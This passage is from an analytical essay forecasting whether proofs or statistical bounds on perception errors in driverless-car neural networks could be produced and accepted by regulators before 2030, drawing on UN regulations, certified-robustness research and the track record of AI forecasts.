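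The Nimrod accident shows that a company can produce a long safety case, and have it independently reviewed, without anyone checking its assumptions against the facts. An error bound wouldn't have prevented the accident, since the danger came from fuel and a hot pipe, and a careful reader could have spotted it. The UN rules partly guard against unchecked assumptions by requiring manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use, but that evidence arrives only after approval.

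The European Commission has been looking for indicators that reveal danger before a crash, and tested several on recordings of human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs gives a score of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead, which means this indicator ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The indicator ranks danger well, but it doesn't yield a crash rate and, like a count of near misses, it leaves out any pedestrian the car doesn't detect.

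The case for audits is strongest for errors that nobody can count before approval, and much weaker for common ones. A developer with thousands of hours of labelled recordings can measure how often its network overlooks pedestrians, and an authority could ask for that figure and still carry out the audit. A bound for claim C itself depends on good procedures, such as keeping the test recordings away from the engineers. The new rules allow a manufacturer to include such a bound in its safety case but don't require one. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, by the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning and not the "definitive validation" of the technology, which seems right.

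### What claim E would need

Authorities have already approved cars that rely on neural networks without evidence for claim B or claim C. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives on motorways at up to 60 km/h, under Regulation No. 157. That regulation sets no limit on how often the perception software can be wrong. Waymo obtained its California permits under rules that also require no such limit. Manufacturers will be able to gain approval under Regulation No. 185 without meeting one either.

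A change in the UN rules could make error bounds compulsory, but there is little time for it to take effect before 2030. GlobalAutoRegs lists a second phase of drafting, with intermediate proposals due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. Regulation No. 185 is expected to enter into force a year after the working party approved it in January 2026. At the same pace, the final proposals would apply from about January 2030, just after the deadline for claim E, so only the intermediate proposals could apply in time.

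End-to-end networks are the most likely reason for a new requirement. Japan has raised concerns about their "black-box" nature, including how hard it is to reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident. However, its proposal from October 2026 is to identify the issues first, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules, so a compulsory error bound by January 2028 would be surprising.

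Claim E therefore depends on a company volunteering the evidence. A developer of an end-to-end system might have a reason to, because it can't easily explain the network's decisions in a safety case and may need another way to persuade the authority. EU law also allows exemptions for new technologies that don't fit the existing rules, if the applicant shows with test results that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. A statistical bound on missed pedestrians would suit such an application, as would a proof for claim B, although no one has one.

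The authority would then have to rely on the bound and say so publicly. It would need experts who can check the sampling and the labels, or who can rerun the verifier on the weights the car uses. The public statement may be harder to get than the approval, since safety cases contain trade secrets and authorities don't normally publish their reasoning in detail. Outsiders couldn't tell an approval based partly on a confidential error bound from one based on audits and track tests, and it wouldn't count towards claim E.

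## How fast the evidence could arrive, and how similar forecasts have fared

Researchers, carmakers and authorities have just under 39 months from October 2026 to produce evidence for the five claims. A forecaster can judge whether that is enough by looking at how long similar achievements took (a *reference class*), extending a measured trend, or listing the required steps and estimating each one.

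For claims B and E, the closest reference class is mathematical proofs about aircraft software. In November 2003, a program called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 could not make certain errors, such as dividing by zero. An agreed way of submitting such proofs, the aviation supplement DO-333, followed eight years later, in 2011. It was for conventional software, not neural networks. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that three years is short.

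When a claim needs steps $S_1$ to $S_n$ in order, its probability is

$$P(S_1)\;P(S_2\mid S_1)\;\cdots\;P(S_n\mid S_1,\dots,S_{n-1}).$$

If five steps are needed and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is about 33%. People who find every step likely can therefore overestimate the chance of the whole chain. They can also underestimate it by treating the steps as unrelated. A company that hands its recordings to an independent body has probably already decided to publish the outcome, so publication is much more likely once the recordings have been handed over.

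### How well people have predicted AI progress

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests by 30 June 2022. One test measures *adversarial robustness*, defined here as the share of CIFAR-10 photographs a network still labels correctly after an attack program has searched for the most harmful small pixel changes.

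| Test | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial robustness (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress fell short of the prediction only on the robustness test, by 3.8 points. That result was still within the range, so it is weak evidence that robustness improves more slowly than people expect. The mathematics result came out on the day the forecasts closed. If it had appeared a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better, and the same kind of luck can affect any claim with a fixed deadline.

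Steinhardt made his own 2023 forecasts of AI performance in mathematics and general knowledge by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. He reports in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) that both results fell near the middle of his ranges. He had forgotten that newer models would train on more data, but most of the sources he did list contributed. He judged that the forecasting platform Metaculus had done about as well as he had, and that AI experts in another tournament had done better than generalist forecasters with strong records.

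Test scores seem easier to predict than what people do with the technology. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed 421 people's predictions about 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They did worse on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. They were further off on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it came to $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. A forecast for claim E therefore deserves less confidence than one for claim A, because claim A resembles a test score, while claim E depends on what companies and authorities choose to do.

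The general record of AI forecasts doesn't show whether to adjust a forecast towards faster or slower progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI progress, but people who expect fast progress tend to be the ones who make striking short-term predictions. Coefficient Giving (2023), a grant-maker, cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Overconfidence is easier to demonstrate. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure of. On a question about programming contests, their ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them can turn out to be right.

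### Robustness with and without a proof

Claim A concerns small pixel changes, so the robustness trend is directly relevant to it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best network on RobustBench, a public ranking, correctly labels 75.28% of CIFAR-10 photographs under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. That is almost nine percentage points above the 2022 figure. However, the newest of the 98 networks in this category dates from 2024, so either progress has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting their networks.

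A network that survives one attack might still fail against a stronger one, so surviving does not certify it. The proven figures are much lower. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compare training methods for networks meant to be verified, including their own, AD-CERT.

| Training method | Accuracy, trained for 2/255 | Proven at 2/255 | Accuracy, trained for 8/255 | Proven at 8/255 |
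|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet (special architecture) | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Researchers began training networks with interval arithmetic around 2018. At 8/255, the newer methods for ReLU networks beat a well-tuned version of it by only half a point. At 2/255 they beat it by nine points, but recent progress is slow there too. The best proven share was about 63% in 2024 and is 65% now. If it rises another point a year, it would reach about 68% by the end of 2029.

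Better verifiers would hardly raise these figures. Under attack, Melis and colleagues' 8/255 network labelled only 36.7% of the photographs correctly, so even a perfect verifier could add less than one percentage point to the 35.8%. Networks trained only to resist attacks are more accurate but harder to verify. The one that AD-CERT learned from at 8/255 labels 73.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and withstands the attack on 42.0%, but α,β-CROWN couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten photographs in 1,000 seconds each. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested similar networks on 500 photographs and obtained proofs for 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

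Claim A could still come true despite the slow progress here, because it requires a proof only for chosen photographs, not for a high share of all photographs. The slow progress is a worse sign for claim B, because a bound across a whole ODD can't leave out a third of the scenes.

### Forecasts of driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. It never did, and in October 2022 it ended its support for Argo AI, the company that was developing its driving software. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have robotaxis in 2020, wherever regulators allowed them. Tesla started carrying passengers in June 2025, in part of Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

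Sceptics have been wrong as well. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. That service may not strictly meet his description, because remote assistants help the cars and passengers sometimes have to walk to a suitable kerb, but his date was probably about eight years too late.

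Forecasts from companies with a product to sell were too early, while a critic's was too late. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, published in January 2024, people in the industry expected robotaxis to be available on a large scale by 2030. Their expected dates had slipped by two to three years since the previous survey in 2021.

All of these forecasts are about cars driving themselves, not about certifying them. The success of driverless taxis may even make claims B and C less likely, because it shows that a company can run a large commercial service without publishing an error bound for any of its networks.

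### What could speed things up

AI systems now write much of the code in AI research, and in 2026 they produced mathematical proofs that software could check. Both skills are useful for verification. An AI coding tool has helped produce the verifier vibecheck, and AI systems could also write the small programs that check a verifier's proofs. Verifiers also run on graphics processors, so they benefit from the same hardware investment as the networks they analyse.

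Progress in training may matter more. AD-CERT uses *distillation*, in which one network (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,D+\alpha\,B .$$

$D$ measures how far the student's answers on attacked images differ from the teacher's answers on the unaltered ones. $B$ is the worst loss that interval arithmetic allows over all permitted pixel changes. Increasing $\alpha$ makes the network easier to verify but tends to reduce accuracy. De Palma uses a similar mix, with a weight on the interval bounds of 0.01 for changes of 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255. The larger weight is consistent with the much lower accuracy at 8/255. At 2/255, adding the teacher raised accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and the proven share from 63.5% to 64.4%.

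Waymo already trains student networks for its cars, so a company like it could in principle add a term such as $B$ to that training. However, the students in both studies have only seven layers and take images of at most 64 × 64 pixels.

A new kind of network could bring a larger gain. SortNet's design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, which gives it a 4.6-point lead over AD-CERT at 8/255, compared with the half point that better training has added for ReLU networks. If AI systems help researchers find a design that is both accurate and easy to verify, the trend since 2018 will be a poor guide. That possibility is the best reason to keep an open mind about claim B.

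Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited programming help. Verification would still take exponential time in the worst case. Even if an AI system wrote a scene model in an afternoon, testing the model would require pictures of real fog. Claim C would also need recordings and labels that don't depend on the developer's own networks.

### What could slow things down

Driving networks have grown faster than the networks that researchers can verify. In 2017, networks of 300 neurons were hard to verify with Reluplex. In 2026, Ghalan and colleagues bounded the steering of a network with 101,888 neurons, a doubling in size about every 14 months. From NVIDIA's steering network of 2016 to Alpamayo 1, the number of parameters doubled about every eight months. At these rates, the gap would grow more than fourfold by the end of 2029. The comparison is crude because each rate rests on two hand-picked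 networks, the number of varying inputs often affects verification more than size does, and companies shrink their networks to fit into a car.

Robust networks also tend to be less accurate, even when their robustness hasn't been proven. Bunzel compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. Averaged over all entries, the robust ones were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. The best robust networks have narrowed the gap, but a carmaker would have to accept some loss of accuracy in ordinary driving to get a guarantee about rare cases.

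Vehicle programmes are slow too. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA announced plans in June 2020 to develop a computer and driving software for future Mercedes cars, and the first of these cars, the CLA, reached customers in 2025. At that pace, a similar programme started today with a verifiable network as one of its goals would finish around 2031, so only an update to cars already on the road could meet the deadline.

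### Working back from December 2029

The latest possible starting dates follow from counting backwards. For claim B, the final steps might look like this.

| Step | Time allowed | Closest known duration | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rerun the proof and publish the result | 6 months | No precedent | July 2029 |
| The developer verifies the final weights | 3 months | 23 days for one simulated braking task with 32 × 32 images; up to 12 days for De Palma's small classifiers | April 2029 |
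| The developer trains, tests and releases the network as a software update | 12 months | 5 years for the Mercedes-Benz programme, including new hardware | April 2028 |
| Researchers define the disturbance set and test it against real fog | 12 months | One winter at least | April 2027 |

The time allowances are guesses where there is no precedent, and most of them favor claim B. Allowing three months for the proof assumes that someone has already found a way to verify a network of that size. The developer could save several months by training the network while researchers are still photographing fog. But the winter of 2027–28 is probably the last one that leaves time to correct a disturbance set that turns out to be wrong.

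Claim E is easier to establish through claim C, because the statistical method already exists. To show with 99% confidence that its system overlooks a pedestrian at most once in a million hours, a carmaker would need 4.6 million hours without a failure.

| Step | Time allowed | Closest known duration | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority assesses the evidence and publishes its reasons | 11 months | 11 months from the start of UN Regulation No. 157 to the approval of Drive Pilot | February 2029 |
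| The carmaker records the driving, and an independent body counts the errors | 15 months | 15 months for 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day | November 2027 |
| The parties agree on the ODD, the definition of an error and the labelling method | 9 months | No precedent | February 2027 |

Waymo could do the driving much faster. Its fleet has recently driven 17 million miles a month, or about 850,000 hours at 20 mph, and at that pace it would cover 4.6 million hours in less than six months. A carmaker could also choose a weaker limit, such as one overlooked pedestrian in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that would take 460,000 hours of driving, which 1,000 cars would finish in about six weeks, so preparations could start as late as March 2028. There is therefore enough time to take this route before 2030, if a company chooses to.

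If the authority relied on a proof for claim B instead, it would need the finished proof 11 months before the deadline. Every date in the first table would be 11 months earlier, and work on the disturbance set should have started in May 2026.

AI tools could shorten some of these steps but not others. If they cut a year of programming and proof search to a month, the project would save 11 months. Tests in fog would still have to wait for foggy weather, and 1,000 cars could still drive no more than 24,000 hours a day in total. An authority might use AI tools to read a safety case faster, but it would still have to judge whether the case was convincing.

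### Early signs in 2027 and 2028

Some events in the next two years would show which of the claims are on course.

| When | What to look for | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A research group names its road photographs before running a verifier, then publishes all the results, including the failures | A |
| 2027 | A second robotaxi operator publishes its mileage and a list of crashes that outsiders can check | D |
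| March 2027 | The UN guidance on automated driving names a statistical bound on perception errors as suitable evidence for a safety case | E |
| By April 2028 | A verifier bounds the error of a network that already drives on public roads, over a disturbance set tested against real pictures | B |
| 2028 | An independent body publishes a count of overlooked pedestrians from recordings that the developer's engineers have never seen | C |

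The sign for claim B is the most informative, because its absence would nearly settle the question. If nobody has bounded the error of a production network by April 2028, even for a single disturbance such as a slightly turned camera, a developer would have 20 months before 2030 to bound it for a whole ODD. The guidance is a weaker sign, because a sentence permitting statistical bounds would be easy to add, and a carmaker would still have to submit such a bound.

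A count of overlooked pedestrians would be useful even if the result were bad. Suppose an independent body found three in 10,000 hours. With 99% confidence, the system would then overlook at most about one pedestrian per 1,000 hours. That limit would be far too high, but the published count would show that a company can let outsiders measure its network's errors and report what they find.
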